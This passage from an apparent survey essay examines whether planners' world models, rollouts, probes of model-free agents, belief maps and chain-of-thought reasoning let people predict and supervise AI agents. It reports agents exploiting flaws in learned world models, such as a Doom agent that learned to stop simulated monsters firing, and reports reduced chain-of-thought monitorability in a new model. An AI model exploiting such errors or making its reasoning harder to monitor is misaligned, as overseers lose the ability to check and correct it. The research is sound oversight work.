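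The high accuracy on MuZero's actions also shows that the agent's later choices were closely related to the displayed plan. This was not guaranteed, because MuZero ran a new search at each of the five steps and could have abandoned the plan at any of them. The predictor may have learned to correct for regular departures from the plan, though, so 87% is not the share of plans that MuZero carried out exactly.

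### Simulating a policy instead of reading a plan

Chung and colleagues also tried predicting the behavior of the model-free agents without looking inside them. They trained a world model alongside each agent, but the agent never used it. To make a forecast, they placed the trained policy in that model, let it play five steps, and gave the predictor the resulting rollout. An engineer could make the same kind of forecast for DreamerV3.

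Simulating agents in a world model predicted their actions better than the planners' own plans did. The world models were close to perfect, so DRC and IMPALA behaved in them almost exactly as they did in the real game, and the simulations showed whether they would step on the blue square. This suggests that predicting what an agent will do requires a good world model, but that the model need not be part of the agent.

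The researchers did not simulate the planners in this way, so the comparison is between different agents. A simulated planner has to plan at each simulated step, which would have required a world model that stayed accurate for ten steps instead of five. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether simulating MuZero would work better than reading its plan.

Accurate world models are also hard to get outside puzzles. The researchers repeated the experiment under three conditions that made the world model worse:

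- They used a much smaller network for the model, which made more mistakes.
- They cancelled the agent's action at random 25% of the time, which the model could not anticipate because it always predicts a single outcome.
- They displayed the player's character at a random spot within one step of its true position.

Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they came from the planners' plans than when they came from simulated policies. Chung and colleagues suggest that an agent can plan adequately without predicting the future perfectly, while a policy run in a bad simulation encounters states it never saw in training and may act differently than it would in the real game. For the blue square, neither method was consistently better.

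A reviewer would have seen errors like those in the researchers' sample predictions. The small model drew a box going through a wall and lost the blue square. Under random cancellations, the character gradually faded from the picture, and it vanished when its position was uncertain. A plan can thus be a good guide to an agent's moves but misrepresent their consequences, which are what a reviewer most needs to judge.

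### What the Sokoban result covers

Chung and colleagues list the small number of environments and algorithms as limitations. Sokoban is also a favourable case for reading plans, because a plan is a short list of moves on a small grid, the world changes only when the player acts, and nothing in the default game is random. Hamrick and colleagues' results suggest that search matters moderately in Sokoban, less than in Go but more than in most of the Atari games they tried, so the link between plan and action could be stronger or weaker in other environments.

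A network, rather than a person, read the plans. It had seen up to 50,000 examples of the agent's behavior and could learn which parts of a plan to trust. A human reviewer would usually have far less experience with a given agent and would read the plans one at a time. Chung and colleagues also mention that a false alarm from such forecasts could lead people to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything wrong.

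Chung and colleagues also added a training loss that penalised the squared difference between the predicted picture of the game and the real one, which made the world models reproduce the whole visible state, including the blue square. They gave MuZero the world model from Thinker, which predicts the visible state. The published MuZero has neither this loss nor this world model, so its rollouts would contain moves and values but no pictures of the board.

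Designers could add such a loss with little harm to performance. Chung and colleagues found that it did not harm the agents' play. When Hamrick and colleagues had MuZero reconstruct its observations, its final scores hardly changed and it usually started learning sooner. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) varied the weight of a similar loss in Go and Breakout and found no clear trend in playing strength. In Go the decoded boards were clear at every weight, although low weights produced misplaced stones in one corner, around a ko (a position where the players could recapture each other's stone forever if the rules allowed it).

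Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with another game or a human reader, but the question of whether a predicted future produces the action has come up again in robotics.

### Robots that generate a video of what they will do

A world action model is a network that generates a short video of the near future together with the robot's next actions. Most start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, a process called denoising. Such a robot seems ideal for a reviewer because it produces a video of what it plans to do. But generating video is slow, so in 2026 several groups asked whether the robots needed it. Their findings indicate how much the video influences the actions.

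*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that learns to predict video in training but generates none when it acts. On RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, it succeeded in 91.8% of trials, compared with 90.6% for a version that generated video and actions together and 91.3% for one that generated video first and derived actions from it. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8%. The policy evidently benefited from learning to predict the future, much as Dreamer's actor does, and could then act just as well without generating a prediction.

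Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, found a similar tie on familiar tasks, with 97.75% success for a policy that generated the future and 96.85% for one that did not. The policy that generated the future did much better in unfamiliar conditions. It succeeded in 67.7% of trials against 53.8% when lighting, camera angle and layout changed, and in 69.9% against 5.9% on tasks the robot had seen only in videos without recorded actions. *GlanceWAM* (2026) also found that predicting images at the moment of action helped, with a gain of 7.8% on simulated kitchen tasks.

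*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) points out that comparisons between separately trained policies can't establish that the generated future causes the action. Zhou and colleagues instead altered a single trained policy. They stopped its video generator after different numbers of denoising steps and let the policy choose its actions from whatever the generator had produced. Almost all the benefit came from the first step, when the future frames were still pure noise. The remaining nine steps, which turn the noise into video, never added more than 1.8 points to the success rate.

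This weakens the case for supervising such a robot by watching its film. The network's internal processing of the future clearly affects what the robot does, but the film comes mostly from later steps that made almost no difference to the robot's success. The film could still be a good forecast, because it comes from the same network and the same first step.

The influence of the predicted future also varies. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) found that a robot's actions were more sensitive to the distant part of the prediction while it was approaching an object, and to the near part once it was grasping or placing something. A reviewer who watched the end of the predicted video during a grasp would be looking at the part that affected the action least. The parts of the scene that a viewer would look at may also not be the ones that affect the action. *Making Foresight Actionable* (2026)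 tested this by overwriting a world action model's internal states one image region at a time. In one example, the region that most influenced the action was a person standing in the background.

Some developers now check whether the generated video matches the robot's actions. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a second network to infer the robot's movements from the video, then compares them with the actions the robot proposes to take. A mismatch would warn a reviewer that the video shows something other than what the robot is about to do. A match indicates only that the two outputs agree, and the researchers treat whether the real world will follow the video as a separate uncertainty.

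The films can be accurate. *GreenWAM* (2026) compared the predicted camera images with the real ones after each chunk of actions. In successful trials in familiar scenes, the predictions were a median of 9.6 decibels better than a baseline that repeated the last image, which corresponds to a squared error about nine times smaller. In one failed trial, the film correctly showed the robot leaving the blocks in the wrong order, so a reviewer could have stopped the robot in time. In another failed trial, in a scene with randomised conditions, the film did not match what happened.

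Automated judges have had little success at picking good plans from such predictions. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, took 48 moments from simulated kitchen tasks, sampled 16 candidate actions at each, and ran every candidate to the end. Picking at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time, and picking with hindsight 79.2%. They then had various scoring methods, including measures of image quality and judgements by a vision-language model, choose among the predicted images, but none closed much of that gap. In a separate test on 24 tasks, two versions of the vision-language judge gave all four candidates the same score in 60% and 79% of decisions.

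The judges had a hard task because each prediction showed only one point in the future rather than a video, and at 42 of the 48 moments every candidate led to the same outcome. At the other six, most candidates failed, and the scoring methods often missed the ones that would have worked. Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether the predicted images left out the difference between success and failure or the judges overlooked it.

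## Whether model-free policies are as closed as the comparison assumes

The planner's table of times and risks is more informative than the delivery robot's model-free policy output, "detour, 0.9", but an engineer can learn about the policy from more than a single output. She can change its inputs and see how its choice changes, examine the activations inside the network, or have the agent record extra information while it learns.

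### Questioning a policy about the world

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider this theorem weak, because the "model" in it can be a rule that takes the same action in every state. They prove the more useful result that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can work out how its environment behaves, whether or not its designers gave it a world model.

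The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can get from any state to any other and has at least two actions available. Given a goal and the history so far, it chooses an action without randomness. A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger, or choices between sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

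For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is a failure rate. If the best possible delivery robot would complete a round 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must complete it at least 72% of the time.

Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, and the error is at most

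|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The bound gets tighter as the agent handles deeper goals and as it fails less often. With δ = 0.1, it gives these limits:

| Goal depth n | Largest error if the true probability is 0.2 | Largest error if the true probability is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.066 |
| 101 | 0.060 | 0.021 |
| 1,001 | 0.019 | 0.007 |
| 10,001 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The last column uses the delivery robot's collision risk in the corridor. Even if the robot could handle goals with 101 subgoals, the error could be as large as the risk itself, so an engineer could not rule out that the corridor was perfectly safe. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions, and many of the events a supervisor worries about are rare. These error figures are worst-case limits, though, and the error shrinks faster when δ is very small and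 n is large.

Richens and colleagues prove the theorem by describing which choices to offer the agent. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often somebody steps out of a doorway when the robot enters the corridor, and the true probability is 0.2. She tells the robot to enter the corridor 50 times, returning to the start each time, and lets it choose between two goals, meeting somebody at most r times or meeting somebody more than r times. The robot can't influence who steps out, so if it is competent it will pick the more likely outcome, and its actions will show which one it picked.

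At r = 9, "more than 9" has a probability of 0.56, so the robot chooses it. At r = 10, "at most 10" has a probability of 0.58, so the robot switches. The engineer can infer from the switch that the probability is about 0.2. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, so the error depends on δ.

The engineer needs only the policy's answers, so she could use this method on an agent whose developer keeps the weights secret. But probes require access to the activations, and researchers have to fit them to each agent separately.

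Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, using longer records to produce more capable agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

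The procedure estimates one transition at a time. Even this toy environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so asking 50 questions about each would take 100,000 in total. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable algorithms to future work.

### What the answers leave out

An engineer who recovers a world model in this way still doesn't know what the agent is trying to do, because she supplied the goals herself. Richens and colleagues distinguish their procedure from planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure infers the world model from a policy and a goal, but a supervisor worried about an agent's intentions usually doesn't know the goal.

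The procedure could also mislead her about an agent with an aim of its own. If the robot had learned in training to avoid people, it might choose "at most r" even at r = 5, and the engineer would conclude that people rarely step out of the doorway. The theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because the theorem assumes that an agent pursues whatever goal it receives nearly as well as possible. A supervisor can't assume this, since whether the agent pursues the goals it receives is part of what she is trying to find out.

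A competent agent's answers reveal how the world works, which may differ from what the agent itself predicts. Richens and colleagues say they set out to recover the real dynamics, not the agent's "subjective" model. An auditor may need the subjective model, for example to discover that a robot avoids a safe corridor because it overestimates the danger. The same algorithm recovers the subjective model if the engineer assumes instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. Richens and colleagues also don't claim that the agent uses the recovered model to plan.

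*General agents need world models*, a poster by Richens, Abel and colleagues on the same result, suggests that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to verify the agent's plans and behavior. For a model-free agent, this would mean running the policy inside the recovered model to predict what would happen, much as Chung and colleagues did with models they trained separately. The predictions would be least reliable for rare events, whose recovered probabilities may be badly wrong.

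*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, and shows that less capable agents also contain a world model. Agents that pursue only immediate results remain an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed one that performs optimally on goals for the next step but whose choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

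Many model-free agents also take no goal as input. The delivery robot's policy learned one task, so the engineer cannot offer it a choice between two goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) covers the related case of an agent that must perform many tasks but sees only its own history, without task labels. Whatever such an agent has learned about the world must be in its memory, so an engineer would have to look inside the network to find it.

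### Reading planned moves in a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside DRC, the recurrent model-free agent that Chung and colleagues also tested on Sokoban. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers for every square. DRC updates these memories three times before each move.

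The researchers guessed that if DRC planned, it would represent its plans square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can take one of five values: up, down, left, right or never.

The researchers ran the agent for 3,000 games, recorded what it did, and trained linear probes to predict the two facts from the 32 numbers in the agent's memory at each square. Each probe had only 160 weights, so it was unlikely to be computing the plan itself. As a check, they trained similar probes on the board instead of the agent's memory, and these were far less accurate.

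The probes' readings, drawn on the board as arrows, mostly formed connected routes for the player and paths from boxes to targets, though some had gaps. The arrows changed while the agent was deciding what to do. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent dropped a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the readings predicted its later behavior better as the memory updates went on.

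To test whether these plans influenced the agent's actions, the researchers designed 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for walking and 200 for pushing a box. DRC normally takes the short route. They edited its memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar size.

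| What the edit was meant to change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random edits sometimes worked, perhaps because any large disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it. Their success varied widely between random probes. The trained probes did better in every layer, but the evidence is much weaker for boxes in the first layer than for the player's route in the third.

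These edits directly test whether a plan produces an action. Chung and colleagues could predict MuZero's moves from its plans, but they did not change the plans to see whether the moves changed. The evidence that DRC's hidden plans cause its actions is therefore stronger than their evidence for MuZero's visible plans.

Bush and colleagues also checked when the plans appeared in training. They saved a copy of the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million. Copies with clearer plans, as measured by the probes, gained more from extra time to think, which suggests the arrows are related to planning.

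The researchers chose their two concepts because the future of a square in Sokoban depends on its immediate neighbours, and because DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Engineers studying the policy of a delivery robot that works from camera images would have no such hints, and might not know whether to look for routes, doorways or a concept that has no name. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays a version of Pac-Man, and in a different type of network that plays Sokoban. They say that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

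Reading a policy's plans also doesn't reveal everything those plans would affect, as the blue square in Chung and colleagues' experiment showed.

### From probes to single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the same kind of agent without probes. Each of DRC's three layers has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square, so a person can view it as a map of the board. They inspected all 96 maps by hand. In 20 of them, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. Others show the next move or the positions of targets, boxes and the player. The researchers found no pattern in the remaining 21.

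Some of these maps cover about the next ten moves, and others extend further ahead, so the agent can keep plans for two boxes that will cross the same square at different times.

To confirm the labels, the researchers erased what the 59 "path channels" had stored from earlier steps, which cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Group size did not explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

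They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action, and compared the success rate with that of edits based on probes. Across 10,000 moves, edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time and edits to the player channels 53.2%, compared with 82.5% and 20.7% for the probe-based edits. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's behavior well and still lead an engineer to edit some of the wrong channels.

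Because individual channels hold the plan, they could also examine the weights that build it. Some weights start a route beside a box or a target. Others extend a route by one square in its current direction, and weaker ones let it turn. The weights thus encode how each move changes a position, which is part of what an explicit world model would contain. Negative values appear at obstacles and spread back along a route until they erase it. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

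Understanding these weights gave the researchers some control over the agent. DRC had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it could solve a 40 × 40 level when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

Taufeeque and colleagues also learned about the agent's preferences, which the question-and-answer procedure of Richens and colleagues cannot reveal. The channels contain no penalty for long routes, even though the training reward deducted 0.1 for every step. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it needs fewer extensions and connects the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They consider the gap between the reward and the agent's learned preferences benign, but it shows that researchers can find such gaps by studying a policy's internals.

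They found the same mechanisms in four other agents trained from different random starting points. But DRC is a small network that plays one puzzle game, and researchers have needed several studies since 2024 to explain part of it. The designers of an explicit planner, by contrast, know from the start where its transition model is.

### Recording what an agent expects while it learns

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, argue that engineers may have to start collecting an agent's expectations during training. They study agents that learn a value, Q(s, a), for each action. This is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then keeps taking the actions it considers best. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

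A value, like the estimate from the delivery robot's critic, doesn't show which events it is based on. A score of 46 could mean 45 seconds with a collision risk of 0.001, or 26 seconds with a risk of 0.02. Yau and colleagues give a small example in which an agent goes up or down and then makes one more choice, and the best reward it can reach is 2 either way. The starting state has a value of 2 whichever branch the agent expects to follow, so nobody can infer the branch from that value.

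"What Did You Think Would Happen?" claims in its abstract to prove that general methods for explaining an agent's intended outcomes after training are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. The theorem is narrower, since it covers environments with more than one optimal policy and its proof concerns what people can infer from values. The researchers who studied DRC read its memory instead, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem.

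Yau and colleagues propose that the agent keep a "belief map" H(s, a) alongside each value. The map records how often the agent expects to be in each state, and take each action there, after it takes action a in state s. Whenever the algorithm updates the value, it updates the map by the same rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a\*) − Q(s, a) ]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a\*) − H(s, a) ]

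In these formulas r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the next state and a\* is the action with the highest value there. The learning rate α sets the size of each update, and γ discounts later events. The term 1(s, a) is a map with a one at the present state and action and zeros everywhere else. The value therefore adds up expected rewards, while the map adds up expected visits. If R lists the reward for each state and action x, the two match exactly:

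Q(s, a) = sum over all x of H(s, a)[x] × R[x]

A map for the delivery robot might list 45 expected seconds of travel and 0.001 expected collisions. With penalties of 1 per second and 1000 per collision, the score is 45 × 1 + 0.001 × 1000 = 46, and the operator can see that nearly all of it comes from delay. Keeping the map doesn't change what the agent learns.

A belief map can also reveal mistakes that simulating the agent would not. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did so because it overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating the agent in the real game would have shown only that it stopped early.

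They also compared the maps for an agent's best and second-best actions. In a task where a taxi collects a passenger, this comparison revealed two equally good routes, a real example of the ambiguity their proof concerns.

The maps match the values exactly when an agent stores every value in a table and starts with zeros. The match is not exact for deep networks, which start from random weights, and Yau and colleagues warn that people could attribute the wrong intention to such an agent. They say the method best suits small problems whose states are easy to picture, and suggest that a larger system could record its expectations in terms of human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess.

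The maps are also less detailed than rollouts. They show how often the agent expects to visit each place but not in what order, so the taxi's outward and return journeys overlap. An operator can compare the expected results of two immediate actions but cannot test a whole plan of her own, because the map assumes that the agent follows its usual policy after the first step. For a deep network, the map is another learned prediction, so she would have to check its accuracy as she would a world model's.

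### Agents that write out their reasoning

LeCun classes agents built on language models as direct predictors of actions, because they have no separate component that predicts consequences. But many of them write out a "chain of thought" before they act, which is reasoning in ordinary language that people can read without a probe or a decoder. If such an agent controlled the delivery robot, it might write that lessons are about to end, predict that the corridor will fill with schoolchildren, and give this as its reason for taking the detour.

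An engineer could test whether the sentence is faithful by editing it, as Bush and colleagues did with DRC's plans. She could change it to say that the school is closed today and see whether the agent now chooses the corridor. If the agent still takes the detour, either its decision did not depend on the sentence or it had another reason that it did not state.

Researchers call a model's reasoning "monitorable" to the extent that someone who reads it can tell what the model is doing. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues helped write a mid-2025 paper that described chains of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI has said that monitoring chains of thought helped its researchers reduce misaligned behavior in its models.

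OpenAI used an evaluation called CoT-Control to test how well reasoning models can control their chains of thought, and found that they struggle to do so. Such models should therefore find it hard to deliberately keep a harmful plan out of the text. The text may still be incomplete, since a model could leave out part of what drives its action without trying to hide anything.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, than in its previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due only to how much the two models write. These results come from OpenAI's own tests, but a company has little reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product.

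The loss matters more because Astra is, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI said it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its chain of thought. The extra monitoring might catch more problems, but it relies on text that, by OpenAI's own account, now gives a monitor less information.

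GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are both language models that write out their reasoning, and neither is the kind of world-model system LeCun advocates. The difference between them supports the view that the contrast between world models and policies is drawn wrongly, at least for agents that reason in text. It also means that developers who have learned to supervise one model by reading its reasoning will have to test the method again on the next.

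## Whether planning adds failures that inspection misses

A plan can fail even when the reviewer reads it correctly and the agent follows it exactly, because the model may have predicted the wrong outcome. All predictors make mistakes, but planning makes them more dangerous because the planner compares many predictions and shows the reviewer the plan with the best predicted outcome. That plan may rank first because it is good or because the model overestimated it.

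### How a search selects for errors

The predicted cost of a plan a is its real cost plus an error:

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a)

In the earlier example of equally good routes, the winner's predicted cost was too low, and the underestimate grew with the size of the search. The table gives the size of this underestimate when errors are independent and normally distributed, first in standard deviations and then in points for the delivery robot, whose errors have a standard deviation of 4 points.

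| Candidate plans | Average error in the winner's favour | The same error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 13 |

This effect is called the optimizer's curse, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. For N candidates and errors of standard deviation σ, *Search or Scoring?* (2026) approximates its size as σ√(2 ln N). This formula gives 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7 for the three rows above, and is somewhat too high for small searches.

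If all the plans are equally good, the reviewer sees a misleading score, but the robot does no worse by following the chosen plan. The robot chooses worse plans when the plans differ in quality and the scoring errors are large compared with those differences. According to *Search or Scoring?*, the best-scoring of many candidates is then usually the most overrated one, and a larger search mainly improves the predicted score.

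Some errors are harmless. If the delivery robot's model underestimated every journey by 5 seconds, the corridor would score 45 and the detour 41, and the robot would still take the detour. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) shows that an error shared by all candidates hardly affects the choice, so a model with a lower average error need not produce better plans. The errors that matter are those that differ between candidates, especially when the best candidates are nearly tied. A search such as the cross-entropy method produces these near-ties because it keeps drawing new plans similar to the best ones it has found.

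Now suppose the model is wrong about the corridor only. The true collision probability is 0.02, but the model puts it at 0.005.

| Route | Predicted time | Predicted collision probability | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30 s | 0.005 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 50 |
| Detour | 45 s | 0.001 | 45 + 1 = 46 | 46 |

The robot takes the corridor. The reviewer sees a table in which every number has a unit, the arithmetic is right and the corridor beats the detour by 11 points. When the predictions were correct, the detour won by only 4. Over a thousand trips, the robot would have about 20 collisions in the corridor instead of the predicted 5. It would have 1 on the detour. The operators' limit of 0.01 would not help, because the software compares it with the same faulty prediction. Only someone who has information about the corridor that the model lacks could object.

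### An agent that learned to stop monsters firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a game based on Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs that monsters throw from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

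One network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second network, trained on recordings of random play, predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. The researchers then evolved a small controller with 1,088 weights to survive as long as possible in the predicted game, and moved it to the real one.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move so that, in some games, the monsters predicted by the model never fired. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could move in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick worked in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller had access to the model's internal state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory.

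To fix this, they made the predictions more random by raising a "temperature" setting. The model is nearly deterministic at low temperatures, and its fireballs become less predictable at high ones.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

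For comparison, random play survived 210 steps in the real game. Choosing the temperature by the scores inside the model would have meant picking 0.10, which gave the worst results of the five in the real game. Even at the best setting, 1.15, results varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556.

The low-temperature results come partly from errors in the model itself, not only from the agent exploiting them. At a temperature of 0.10 the predicted monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any controller would have scored well. A reviewer would have had to know the game to be suspicious of a rollout without fireballs, because it would otherwise have appeared to show an agent standing safely in a room.

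This agent was trained in a model, which is background planning, so it did not compare predictions when it acted. But it had learned its habits from the model's mistakes. If an engineer had simulated the trained agent in the same model to predict its behavior, the simulation would have repeated those mistakes.

### Whether a better model would be enough

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be imperfect and still safe to optimise against. It defines exploitation by how two models rank policies. If J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect in the real world, and Ĵ(π) is the total the model predicts, the model is exploitable when there are two policies such that

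J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The delivery robot's faulty table is a case of this, since the detour is really better and the model ranks the corridor first.

The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as every policy that varies its action probabilities slightly. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and models that rate all policies the same. Exploitation can still occur when the agent is limited to a finite list of policies. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan before a relaxed version of the problem can arise.

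The theorem shows only that some pair of policies is ranked in the wrong order. The two might be almost equally good, or the planner might never consider them. Experiments are needed to measure how often real planners encounter such pairs and how much performance they lose as a result.

### Longer searches and worse plans

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, including LeCun, (2025) studied gradient-based planning, LeCun's method of adjusting each action to lower the predicted cost. They measured the gap between the cost the model predicted for a plan and the cost when a simulator carried it out. In a maze task, the gap grew as gradient-based planning went on, while another planner, the cross-entropy method, had practically no gap.

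One study suggests that following gradients easily leads the planner to states the model never saw in training, where its errors are large. The researchers tried carrying out the planner's plans in the simulator and training the model on what happened, but this did not improve planning. Training the model on small changes to states and actions, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible, let gradient-based planning match or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

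The cross-entropy method turned out to be less safe than this comparison suggested. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested it on several published world models. In one task, called Wall, an agent must go through a door between two rooms. They ran the usual 30 rounds of search and, after each round, ran the current best plan in a simulator.

The success rate on Wall peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. On every problem that allowed a comparison between a plan that worked and a later one that failed, the model gave the failing plan the better score.

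Tian and colleagues call the share of problems that a planner solves at some point in its search and then loses by the end its "adversarial rate". They measured it for 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. Seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less. These are some of the results for the cross-entropy method:

| World model | Task | Problems solved at some point | Lost by the final plan |
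|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall (two rooms and a door) | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWM | Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 137 | 64 (47%) |
| LeWM | Cube (moving a cube with an arm) | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| LeWM | PushT (pushing a block) | 178 | 15 (8%) |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze (a maze) | 50 | 0 (0%) |

The last row agrees with Agrawal and colleagues, who found almost no gap using the same maze and the same type of model, so the two papers are consistent. Whether a search exploits a model depends heavily on the task and the model, so finding little exploitation on one task is weak evidence about another.

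Tian and colleagues also tested whether any score could warn that a plan had stopped working. Using plans from problems that the search had already solved, they measured how well each score separated the plans that still worked from those that no longer did, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The model's predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The best score based only on the model's predictions reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

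The failing plans were also hard for a reviewer to catch because their predicted end states looked normal. On Wall, all but one of these states were as close to the training data as real frames are, and on Cube 95% were. A perfect decoder would probably have produced a realistic picture of the agent at its goal, but in one example the simulator left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

Replanning hides many of these failures. On Wall, the published procedure stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again, and the agent reached 88% success with its second plan. Replanning helps when the agent can recover from a bad first plan, but it can't undo a collision. Someone who approved the first plan because of its predicted outcome would still have approved a plan that failed.

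Some planners do not get worse in this way. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a simulated task with safety limits and measured how far each one's predicted reward exceeded the reward it received. All of them overestimated by similar amounts, between 2.05 and 2.19 when they looked 10 steps ahead and between 2.41 and 2.56 when they looked 30 ahead. The researchers attributed this to how they had trained the estimate of later rewards, and found no evidence that their gradient-based hybrid exploited the model more than random sampling did. A reviewer would still have seen inflated scores, whichever planner produced them.

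### Remedies and their limits

Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to its training data. In the recordings, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both scales, so it underestimated how far an action would move the agent. Its overall error on test data was normal, but the planner exposed the fault by choosing actions that were too large.

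They tried several remedies on the same 148 problems.

| Remedy on Wall | Success of the final plan |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalise plans on which five models disagree | 61% |
| "Round-trip check" | 76% |
| Retrain on corrected positions | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small second network to infer what movement would lead from one predicted state to the next. If the plan specifies a movement of three metres but the network infers a movement of one, the planner adds a penalty. The check adds at most 3.1% to planning time and doesn't require retraining the world model. It brought no significant gain where the search was already sound, and on one block-pushing task success fell from 67% to 52%. Finding out which planners need the check requires carrying out their plans, which is easy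 in a simulator but may be dangerous on a robot.

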